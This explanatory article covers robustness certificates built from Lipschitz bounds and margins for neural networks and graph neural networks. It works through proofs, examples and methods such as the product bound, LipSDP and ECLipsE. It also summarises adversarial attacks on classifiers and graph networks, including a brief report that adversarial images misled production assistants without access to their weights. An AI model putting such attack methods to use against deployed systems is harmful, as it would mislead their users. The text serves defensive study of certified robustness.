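# Robustness certificates from Lipschitz bounds and margins, for neural networks and graph neural networks

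## What are adversarial perturbations, certificates and graph neural networks?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size to a particular input can alter a trained classifier's answer. One kind of certificate needs only two numbers, a Lipschitz bound and a margin. The Lipschitz bound is an upper limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. The margin is the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the bound is small and the margin is large, a small change to the input cannot alter the answer. Researchers developed this idea mostly on image classifiers and have since extended it to graph neural networks, which process linked items such as papers that cite each other or accounts in a social network.

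### Adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers x (the brightness of each pixel in each colour) and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A function called the softmax usually then turns the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so it doesn't change the prediction.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that someone has chosen, usually by numerical search, to make the classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change to each that would make AlexNet assign it to a class they had chosen. AlexNet labelled the altered pictures "ostrich", though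 to a person they look the same as the originals. The average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. A classifier can therefore do well on every randomly perturbed input it is tested on and still misclassify another input close to the original.

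Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that part of the reason is the number of inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn, which grows with n even though each pixel moves by only ε. A shift the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, another image network.

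Recent models still have this weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used techniques about a decade old to mislead production systems that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to their weights.

### Distance, sensitivity and margin

"Small" needs a unit of measurement. Three are standard. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual input numbers:

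- the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any one number.

These distances can be very different for the same perturbation. If every pixel in a grey image of 10,000 pixels shifts by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01, the ℓ2 distance is 1 and the ℓ1 distance is 100. If a single pixel changes from black (0) to white (1) instead, all three distances are 1. A claim of robustness "up to size 1" is therefore meaningless without a stated distance.

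The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

With L = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. This must hold for every pair of inputs, including ones that look nothing like a real photograph. The exact constant of a real network is usually unknown, so people work with a Lipschitz bound, which is any number proved to be at least as large as the constant. The constant and the bound both depend on how distance is measured between inputs and between outputs. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that these two measures can differ, though Euclidean distance is the usual default for both. The inequality applies to the logits, not to the predicted label, which jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary.

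For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other has spectral norm 3. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, has Lipschitz constant 1.

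Szegedy and colleagues had already connected adversarial examples to these norms in 2013. They treated the network as a chain of layers and noted that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the constant of the whole network. For AlexNet's eight weight layers, they computed upper bounds that range from 2.75 for the first convolution to 11 for the fifth. The product of the eight bounds is roughly 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. A bound of that size allows a change of length 0.001 in the picture to move the logits by as much as 790. The paper also pointed out that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist, because it may be far above the network's true constant. It suggested penalising the layer bounds during training.

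Robustness depends on the margin as well as on sensitivity. The margin at a given input is the highest logit minus the second highest. With logits of 5.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and 0.2 for "ship", the margin is 1.5. When the true label is known, as in training or scoring a test set, the margin is usually defined as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so a wrong answer has a negative margin.

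A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the prediction provably cannot change. Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound gives such a radius, up to a constant that depends on the choice of distance. This radius holds with certainty, whereas randomised smoothing, a rival method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives a radius that holds with a stated probability. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a stated size.

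### Robust, certifiable, or not yet broken

A network is robust at an input if no perturbation up to the stated size changes its prediction there, whether or not anyone can prove it. Certifiability is the ability to establish robustness by computation. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that neither property implies the other. Training on aggressively perturbed data may make a network robust without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified using an exact formula for the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but it is still fragile if those distances are tiny.

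Surviving the known attacks does not certify that a network is robust, because an attack is a search for a harmful perturbation and can miss one that exists. The classic example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined nine uncertified defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they disrupted the slope information that the usual attacks follow. Such a defence defeats the standard search but leaves the adversarial examples in place, so a search adapted to the defence can find them.

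Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which it is both correct and robust, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. At a fixed perturbation size, the best available attack overturns 100 of those 900, and a certificate covers 600. The robust accuracy is then between 60% and 80%. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound. The gap alone does not show whether the attack is too weak or the proof too loose.

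A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is trivially certifiable at every radius, but it is useless. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts an input only when the prediction is both certified and correct.

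### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining a pair of nodes. In Cora, a standard test case, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A Cora paper's feature vector has 1,433 entries, which record the words in the paper. The feature matrix X stacks these vectors, one row per node. The adjacency matrix A records the edges. Its entry in row i and column j is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 if not.

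The two main tasks are node classification and graph classification. In node classification, the network labels the nodes of one large graph. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained a network on Cora with the class labels of 20 papers per class, along with all the word vectors and links, and used it to sort other papers into the seven classes. In graph classification, the network assigns a single label to each of many separate graphs, such as molecules. It usually computes node vectors in the same way and then pools them into one vector for the whole graph. Most work on attacks concerns node classification, according to *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025).

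A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node's vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling does this with layers of the form

H′ = σ(ÂHW).

H holds the node vectors that enter the layer, one row per node, and H′ holds those that leave it. In the first layer, H is X. W is a matrix of learned weights that all nodes share. σ is the activation function, typically ReLU, which acts on each entry separately.

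The graph enters the layer through Â, the normalised adjacency matrix. Its construction starts by adding a self-loop to every node, so that the node's own vector counts in the update. Each entry (i, j) of the resulting matrix is then divided by √(dᵢdⱼ), where the degree dᵢ is the number of edges at node i, including the self-loop. The product ÂH replaces every node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, W then mixes the features within each vector, and σ is applied last. Kipf and Welling chose this scaling because a simpler version of the matrix had eigenvalues as high as 2, so applying it repeatedly in a deep network could make the numbers unstable.

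For example, if three nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3, their degrees with self-loops are 2, 3 and 2. Node 1 receives 1/2 of its own vector plus 1/√6, about 0.41, of node 2's. Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 makes every degree 3, so node 1 now receives 1/3 of each of the three vectors. Its weight on node 2 drops from 0.41 to 0.33, although the edge between them is unchanged.

Kipf and Welling's standard network has two such layers, and the second produces one logit per class for each node. A node's logits therefore depend on everything within two steps of it.

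### How an attacker can change a graph

A feature perturbation changes the node vectors but not the edges, for example by adding or removing a few words in a paper's abstract. A structural perturbation adds or removes edges or nodes. An attacker may create false friendships in a social network or inject new nodes, and *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) lists node injection among the effective attacks. The distances used for images also work for features, at least when the features are continuous. Edges are either present or absent, so the natural measure of a structural attack is the number of edges changed.

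An attacker can also change the predicted label of one node in a graph by altering other nodes. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, separated the target node, whose label the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. They picked targets in Cora that their own stand-in model classified correctly, allowed as many changes as the target's degree plus two, and retrained a GCN on the altered graph. The GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly on the clean graph, but only 1% when the attacker could alter the target itself. A weaker, indirect attack, in which the attacker controlled only five of the target's neighbours, lowered accuracy to 67%. Adding random edges to papers of other classes lowered it only to 61%. On the stand-in model, structural changes did more damage than feature changes, and a mixture of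 the two needed only about three changes to flip a label.

An evasion attack happens at test time, after the weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack alters the training data. The two are easy to distinguish for images but less so in node classification because, as Zügner and colleagues explain, the unlabelled test nodes are usually part of the graph on which the network trains. Changing a test node therefore also changes the training data. A Lipschitz certificate holds for fixed weights, so it covers evasion but gives no protection if the network is retrained on the altered graph, which may change both the bound and the margins.

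Defences for graph networks, like those for images, have often failed against attacks designed for them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven popular ones before running any experiment, and designed an attack for each. Most gave little or no improvement over an ordinary GCN, and some did worse. One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which filters out many of the edges that a standard attack adds. The tailored attack favoured edges that the approximation would keep, and the defence failed. Only one of the seven defences took feature perturbations into account.

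Certificates break this cycle. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guarantees against test-time attacks on GNNs have advanced significantly, but that certification against poisoned labels and edges remains largely unexplored.

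## How do a Lipschitz bound and a margin prove that a prediction is stable?

A prediction can change only if another class's logit rises to match the top one. The margin determines how far the logits must move for that to happen, and the Lipschitz bound determines at least how far the input must move to shift them that much. Within that input distance, called the certified radius, the prediction stays the same whether an attacker or a faulty sensor changes the input.

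### The proof

Let F be the function from the input to the logits, L a Lipschitz bound for F in Euclidean distance, y the class that the network predicts at x, and M the margin there. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the prediction. Then at x + δ some rival class j has a logit at least as high as y's. At x, class y led class j by at least M. If y's logit fell by a and j's rose by b, then

a + b ≥ M.

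The Euclidean length of the whole change in the logits is at least √(a² + b²), because movement in the other logits can only add to it. For a given sum a + b, this length is smallest when a and b are equal. With a = b = M/2 it comes to M/√2, so the logits have moved by at least M/√2. The Lipschitz bound allows them to move by at most L times the length of δ. Therefore

L‖δ‖₂ ≥ M/√2.

Every perturbation that changes the prediction has at least this length, so all shorter ones leave it unchanged:

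certified radius = M / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because both logits can move at once. In the earlier example, the logits are 5.0 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog". If only the "dog" logit moves, it has to rise by 1.5 to tie with "cat". If "cat" falls by 0.75 while "dog" rises by 0.75, they meet at 4.25, and the pair has moved a Euclidean distance of about 1.06, which is 1.5/√2. A tie between "cat" and "ship", at 0.2, would require a movement of about 3.4, so the gap between "cat" and the runner-up, "dog", determines the radius.

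The same steps work for any ℓp distance, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. It includes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, and approaches the ℓ∞ distance as p grows. L must now bound the network's sensitivity in ℓp distance, for inputs and logits alike. An equal split is still the cheapest way to close the gap, and the result is

certified radius = M / (2^((p−1)/p) · L).

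The factor is √2 for the ℓ2 norm, 2 for ℓ∞, and 1 for ℓ1. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the larger of the two logit changes, so the gap can close when each logit moves by half of it. The ℓ1 norm adds the two changes, which total the full gap however it is split between the logits.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved the Euclidean version, and *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proved the general one. Other papers write the same constant differently. Brau and colleagues, for instance, divide by the q-th root of 2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

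*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019), a widely used paper, states that a network with ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant K is robust to perturbations smaller than ε if the margin exceeds Kε/2. The derivation above requires a margin of 2Kε, four times as much. A network with a single input t and the two logits t and −t shows that the printed condition is too weak. The network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 1. At t = 0.5 the margin is 1, and the prediction flips when t passes zero, a distance of 0.5 away. The formula M/(2L) gives this radius, whereas the printed condition would certify every radius below 2. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) also gives M/(2L).

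### What the radius depends on

Suppose a network has L = 1 and a margin of 0.7 on a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The certified Euclidean radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. Researchers usually test at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), and sometimes at 1. The prediction for this photograph is certified at the first three radii but not at 1.

The formula also gives the margin that a test radius demands:

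| Test radius | Margin needed if L = 1 | Margin needed if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 72/255 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 108/255 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 141 |

With L = 100 and the same margin of 0.7, the radius shrinks to 0.00495. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this covers changing one colour value of one pixel by one step, but not two.

The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz bound. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises the margin from 0.7 to 7 and the Lipschitz bound from 1 to 10, so the radius stays at 0.495. In a two-class network, however, the softmax probability of the predicted class rises from about 67% to 99.9%. A network can therefore look far more confident without being any harder to fool.

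A Euclidean radius can also allow less change than it seems to when a perturbation affects every pixel. A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by t gives a Euclidean distance of about 55t. A radius of 0.495 therefore covers a uniform shift of about 0.009, or a little over two steps out of 255. The same radius allows a larger change to each value when fewer values change. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that their median radius of 1.02 ruled out every single-pixel attack for more than half of their test images.

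Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was ResNet-56, an ordinary deep image network, and the other was a 1-Lipschitz network. They moved the image in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and also in a random direction perpendicular to it. ResNet-56's margin started at 10.2 and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Its prediction was provably stable over more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's margin reached zero, even though its own margin was about thirty times smaller.

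A margin can fall by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, so the ResNet-56's loss of 10.2 within 0.07 means that its Lipschitz constant L is at least about 100. No certificate can therefore have a radius above 0.07 at that image, however accurately L is computed. The comparison covers a single image, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the typical difference between the two kinds of network.

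Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes one run of the network to get the logits, then a subtraction and a division. L depends on the weights, not the input, so one calculation after training works for every image.

That calculation must not underestimate L. An overestimate makes the radius smaller than necessary but still valid, while an underestimate can make it false. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early inflates the radius. They also describe an audit by Tobler and colleagues of the reference program for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at radius 1.58. More images had adversarial examples within that distance than the program had left uncertified,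 so some certificates were false because of faults in the program, not in the theorem.

### Bounding the gap between two logits

L limits how far the whole logit vector can move, but a prediction changes only when the gap between the largest logit and another closes. An input change that raises every logit by the same amount counts towards L, even though it cannot affect the prediction. A Lipschitz bound on each gap excludes such changes.

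For each rival class j, let Lⱼ be a Lipschitz bound for the difference F_y − F_j. F_j cannot exceed F_y within a distance of (F_y(x) − F_j(x))/Lⱼ from x, so the smallest of these distances over all rivals is a certified radius. In Euclidean distance, √2 · L is always a valid choice for Lⱼ, so this radius need not be smaller than the one from the original formula.

The gain can be large when two classes depend on similar features. In most networks, the last layer multiplies a vector of learned features by a weight matrix with one row per class. If w_y and w_j are the rows for the two classes, and L_sub is a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network before this layer, then L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is a Lipschitz bound for the gap. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments.

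For example, take a two-class network with L_sub = 1 and a weight matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The spectral norm of the matrix is 1.4, so the original formula divides the margin by √2 × 1.4, or 1.98. The difference between the rows is (0.2, −0.2), which has length 0.28. Dividing the margin by 0.28 instead gives a radius seven times as large. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both methods divide by √2 and give the same radius.

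A cruder method bounds each logit separately. If each can change by at most L per unit of distance, the gap can shrink by up to 2L per unit, so the Euclidean radius is M/(2L). The formula with √2 gives a radius about 41% larger because it uses a stronger bound, in which the whole vector of logits moves by at most L per unit. Two logits therefore cannot both move at the full rate in opposite directions.

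The gap version came first, in a local form. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, presented it as the first formal guarantee specific to each input. They used the gradient of the gap, the list of its slopes with respect to each input number. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the gap changes by the sum of its slopes along that line. If the Euclidean length of the gradient is at most G everywhere within distance R of x, the gap shrinks by at most G‖δ‖₂, provided that δ is no longer than R. The prediction is therefore safe up to the smaller of R and the gap divided by G, computed for the rival class that gives the smallest result.

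A larger R lets the guarantee extend further, but it can also raise the bound on the gradient. Suppose there is one rival and the gap is 1. If the gradient has length at most 2 within R = 0.1, that bound would allow a radius of 0.5, but the guarantee stops at 0.1. If the limit is 2.5 within R = 0.4, the certified radius is 0.4. If the ball for R = 1 includes a steep region with gradients of length 10, the certified radius drops back to 0.1. Hein and Andriushchenko use the R that gives the largest certified radius. For other distances, they measure the gradient with the dual norm, for example ℓ1 when the perturbation is measured in ℓ∞.

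As R grows without limit, G becomes a bound for the whole input space, which gives the global certificate again, with a separate constant for each gap. Brau and colleagues mention this as another way to prove the theorem.

Local bounds have to be computed again for each input, and Hein and Andriushchenko derived them only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, their technique would have to treat almost every path from input to output separately. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global bounds computed from the layers' norms, which would make the certified radius up to eight times larger.

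They also objected in principle to global bounds. They argued that an ideal robust classifier has scores that are nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between classes. The sharp transitions determine the global Lipschitz constant, so the certificate is poor even deep inside a region where the scores barely change.

### How close the radius comes to the true distance

No rule that uses only the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L can correctly give a larger radius than this formula. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that every inequality in the proof can hold with equality. For example, suppose a network has one input number t and the logits Lt/√2 and −Lt/√2. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is L, and for positive t its margin is √2 · Lt. The formula gives a radius of t, which is exactly the distance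 to the decision boundary at zero, so any larger radius would be wrong for this network.

For most networks, however, the actual distance to the boundary is larger than the certified radius. The formula assumes that the gap closes at the highest rate that L permits, all the way from x to the boundary. Several things usually prevent this:

- the computed L may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant;
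- the steepest part of the network may be nowhere near x;
- the direction that moves the logits most may move them together and leave the gap between them almost unchanged;
- the nearest point at which the prediction changes may not be a valid image, because some of its pixel values lie below 0 or above 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the shortfall in a convolutional network with ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest change of label, was 0.97. They also estimated how much each stage contributed. The largest part came from the computed bound, which was about 40 times the estimated global Lipschitz constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one would have enlarged the radius by a further factor of only 1.13. That radius would still have been smaller than the smallest harmful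 perturbation DeepFool found, by a factor of 1.82.

These factors are estimates, because the researchers used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, and DeepFool may have missed smaller perturbations. Even so, they suggest that switching from global to local constants matters much less than the quality of the computed bound. After training that rewarded large margins relative to L, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. For a network trained this way, the simple global formula comes fairly close to the distance at which attacks succeed.

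### Signed distance classifiers

It is possible, at least in principle, for the certificate to equal the distance to the boundary at every input. This is easiest to see with two classes and a single score s, where the network predicts one class if s is positive and the other if s is negative. Suppose that s is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. At the nearest boundary point b the score is zero, so

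|s(x)| = |s(x) − s(b)| ≤ ‖x − b‖₂.

The size of the score is therefore a certified radius. It equals the true distance only if the score changes at the maximum rate of 1 along the whole line from x to b.

For example, suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 2 in the plane. One suitable score is 2 − ‖x‖₂, the signed distance to the circle, positive inside and negative outside. Another is 1 − ‖x‖₂²/4 inside the circle and 2 − ‖x‖₂ outside. Both scores are 1-Lipschitz and give the same prediction at every point. At the centre, the first certifies a radius of 2, the exact distance to the boundary. The second certifies a radius of only 1, because it is nearly flat near the centre.

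The first score is a signed distance function, meaning that its absolute value is the distance to the decision boundary and its sign gives the class. A classifier with such a score is called a signed distance classifier, and its certificate equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. A simple example is a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance function of any two-class classifier is 1-Lipschitz. For two inputs in the same class, the distances to the other class differ by at most the distance between the inputs. If the inputs are in different classes, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the line's length.

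This result weakens Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global bounds. Sharp transitions come from the particular scores a network has learned, and a score whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 can give the same decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) applies this to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate for a given task. If the Bayes classifier's score is the signed distance function, the certificate is exact, and no classifier with the same error rate has better certificates.

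Such a score exists, but it can be hard to compute. For an ordinary ReLU network, finding the exact distance to the decision boundary is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead train 1-Lipschitz networks to approximate a signed distance function. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a suitable loss produces this approximation if the training examples for the other side of the boundary are well chosen. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) applies the idea to curves and surfaces. The 1-Lipschitz constraint ensures that the network never overestimates the distance to the surface, even partway through training, and the loss pushes the length of the gradient towards 1 to keep any underestimate small.

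## Why is the Lipschitz constant of a trained network hard to compute?

The hard part of certifying an ordinary trained network is finding a good Lipschitz bound to divide the margin by. No known method computes the exact Lipschitz constant efficiently, and the easiest upper bound to compute is often so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Sharper bounds take far more computation. Some researchers therefore keep the easy bound and train the network so that this bound is small and nearly exact.

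### The product bound

Suppose a network applies a function f and then a function g, with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step layer by layer proves the bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, which is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants (the product bound). In a network of weight matrices separated by ReLUs, this bound equals the product of the matrices' spectral norms, because each ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. The biases, the constants that each layer adds, cancel when one output is subtracted from the other.

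The product bound assumes that every layer stretches a change by the largest possible factor. This can happen only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose a network with two coordinates has layers that alternate between the matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). The first matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix undoes this. After ten layers every vector is back where it started, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1024, and the certified radius is 1024 times smaller than it could be. Adding ReLUs between the layers leaves the true constant at 1, because they only set negative coordinates to zero.

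Rescaling the weights removes the looseness in this case. Halving everything that enters a ReLU neuron and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This kind of rescaling turns all ten matrices into the identity, and the product bound drops to 1. Rescaling can also raise the bound. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. They also searched for the best rescaling of a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

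Rescaling does not remove every kind of looseness in the product bound. For example, if two neurons in a row compute y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always 0 because y is never negative. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is a million.

In another example, 100 neurons each receive the same single input with weight 1, and the output adds half of them and subtracts the other half. The product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the true constant is 0. If the added neurons switch on at a different input from the subtracted ones, the constant is 50. The weights are the same in both cases, so a method that ignores the biases cannot tell the two cases apart.

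According to Kuang and colleagues, earlier experiments found product bounds that were too large by factors ranging from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network just multiplies its input by a single matrix and adds a constant vector. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices whose patterns occur on some region of inputs. With 100 neurons there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰.

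Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for shallow ReLU networks (noted in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025). Finding the exact distance to the decision boundary is also NP-hard. Exact algorithms for the constant can take exponential time. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the constant can still be easy to compute for particular networks, such as the ten-layer example above.

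Lower bounds are much easier to find. For any two inputs, the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs is a lower bound on the constant, and a numerical method can search for pairs that make this ratio large. A lower bound cannot certify robustness, but it limits how loose an upper bound can be. If the upper bound is 6 and the search finds a ratio of 5, the upper bound is at most 20% too high. Kuang and colleagues complain that much of the literature instead calls a bound tight when it is well below the product bound. If the product bound is a million times too large, a bound a thousand times smaller is still a thousand times too large.

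### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) obtained sharper upper bounds in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, LipSDP, uses a property of activation functions that the product bound ignores. A Lipschitz constant of 1 allows any slope between −1 and 1, but the slope of ReLU is never negative. If a neuron's input changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, so

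Δz (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron i a non-negative multiplier tᵢ. Let Δx be the change in the network's input and ΔF the change in its logits. The method looks for the smallest L for which some choice of multipliers satisfies

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖ΔF‖² ≥ Σ tᵢ Δzᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

for all values of Δx and the Δzᵢ. The weight matrices determine ΔF and the Δvᵢ from these values. In the real network the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side cannot be negative either, and L is a Lipschitz bound.

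Both sides are quadratic, so the condition holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix's entries are linear in L² and the multipliers, so minimising L² under this condition is a semidefinite programme. Standard solvers can find its global optimum.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the gain:

F(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x).

The input weights (3, 2) have length √13 and the output weights (1, −1) have length √2, so the product bound is about 5.1. LipSDP gives 3. To check this, set L² = 9, t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 3. The left-hand side of the condition minus the right-hand side is then

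(Δz₁ + Δz₂ − 3Δx)² + Δz₂²,

which is never negative.

The true constant of F is only 1, because F(x) = x for positive x and 0 otherwise. LipSDP cannot find this value because it does not use the biases. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2) has the same weights as F but has slope 3 between x = 0 and x = 1, so 3 is the smallest bound that holds for every choice of biases.

LipSDP requires so much computation that it is practical only for small networks. The matrix in its condition has a row for every neuron, and according to Abdeen and colleagues, the solving time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. At that rate, going from 200 neurons to 200,000 would multiply the time by a billion.

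*ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) reduces the computation by splitting the large problem into one small problem per layer. It passes each layer's result to the next as a matrix that records how far a change can have grown in each direction, whereas the product bound passes on a single number for all directions.

Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE on their MNIST network and obtained a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling alone had achieved more than half of the improvement over the product bound in about a tenth of the time.

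The 2019 paper also included a version of LipSDP with multipliers that link pairs of neurons. Abdeen and colleagues report that Pauli and colleagues later found counterexamples to this version, so its output is not a proven bound. The version with one multiplier per neuron does not have this problem.

### Bounds near one input

A local bound covers only a region around one input, so it can take the biases into account. A common method, bound propagation, starts with a ball around the input and computes the range of values that can reach each neuron. If a neuron's input stays positive throughout the ball, its ReLU has slope 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is 0. The slope remains uncertain only for neurons whose range includes zero.

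For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 2), both neurons are on for every x between 2 and 4, so the local Lipschitz constant within distance 1 of x = 3 is 1, while the global constant is 3. Using the local constant can make the certified radius at x = 3 up to three times as large, but the radius cannot exceed 1 because the local constant is only computed within that distance.

In a larger region around the input, more neurons can switch between on and off. Kuang and colleagues note that this makes bound propagation uninformative over large regions. Xu and Sivaranjani (2026) report in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that their local bounds approach the exact sensitivity at the input as the region shrinks.

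### Training the network to have a small bound

LipSDP is even harder to use during training, because the weights are then unknown as well as the multipliers, so the problem is no longer convex. Abdeen and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation and works one layer at a time. For a weight matrix W, they look for a small number τ such that τI − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. The square root of τ is then at least the spectral norm of W. They test this condition only in a random low-dimensional subspace, and add a penalty to the training loss when the test fails.

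The table compares their networks with networks trained by GloRo and by LipDiff. LipDiff reformulates the semidefinite programme to suit gradient-based training. Each entry gives the Lipschitz bound, then the test accuracy.

| Data and network | GloRo | LipDiff | Abdeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 26.0 (99%) | 14.8 (98%) | 15.1 (98.8%) |
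| CIFAR-10, 3 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 35.5 (77%) | 14.8 (80%) | 13.6 (83.1%) |
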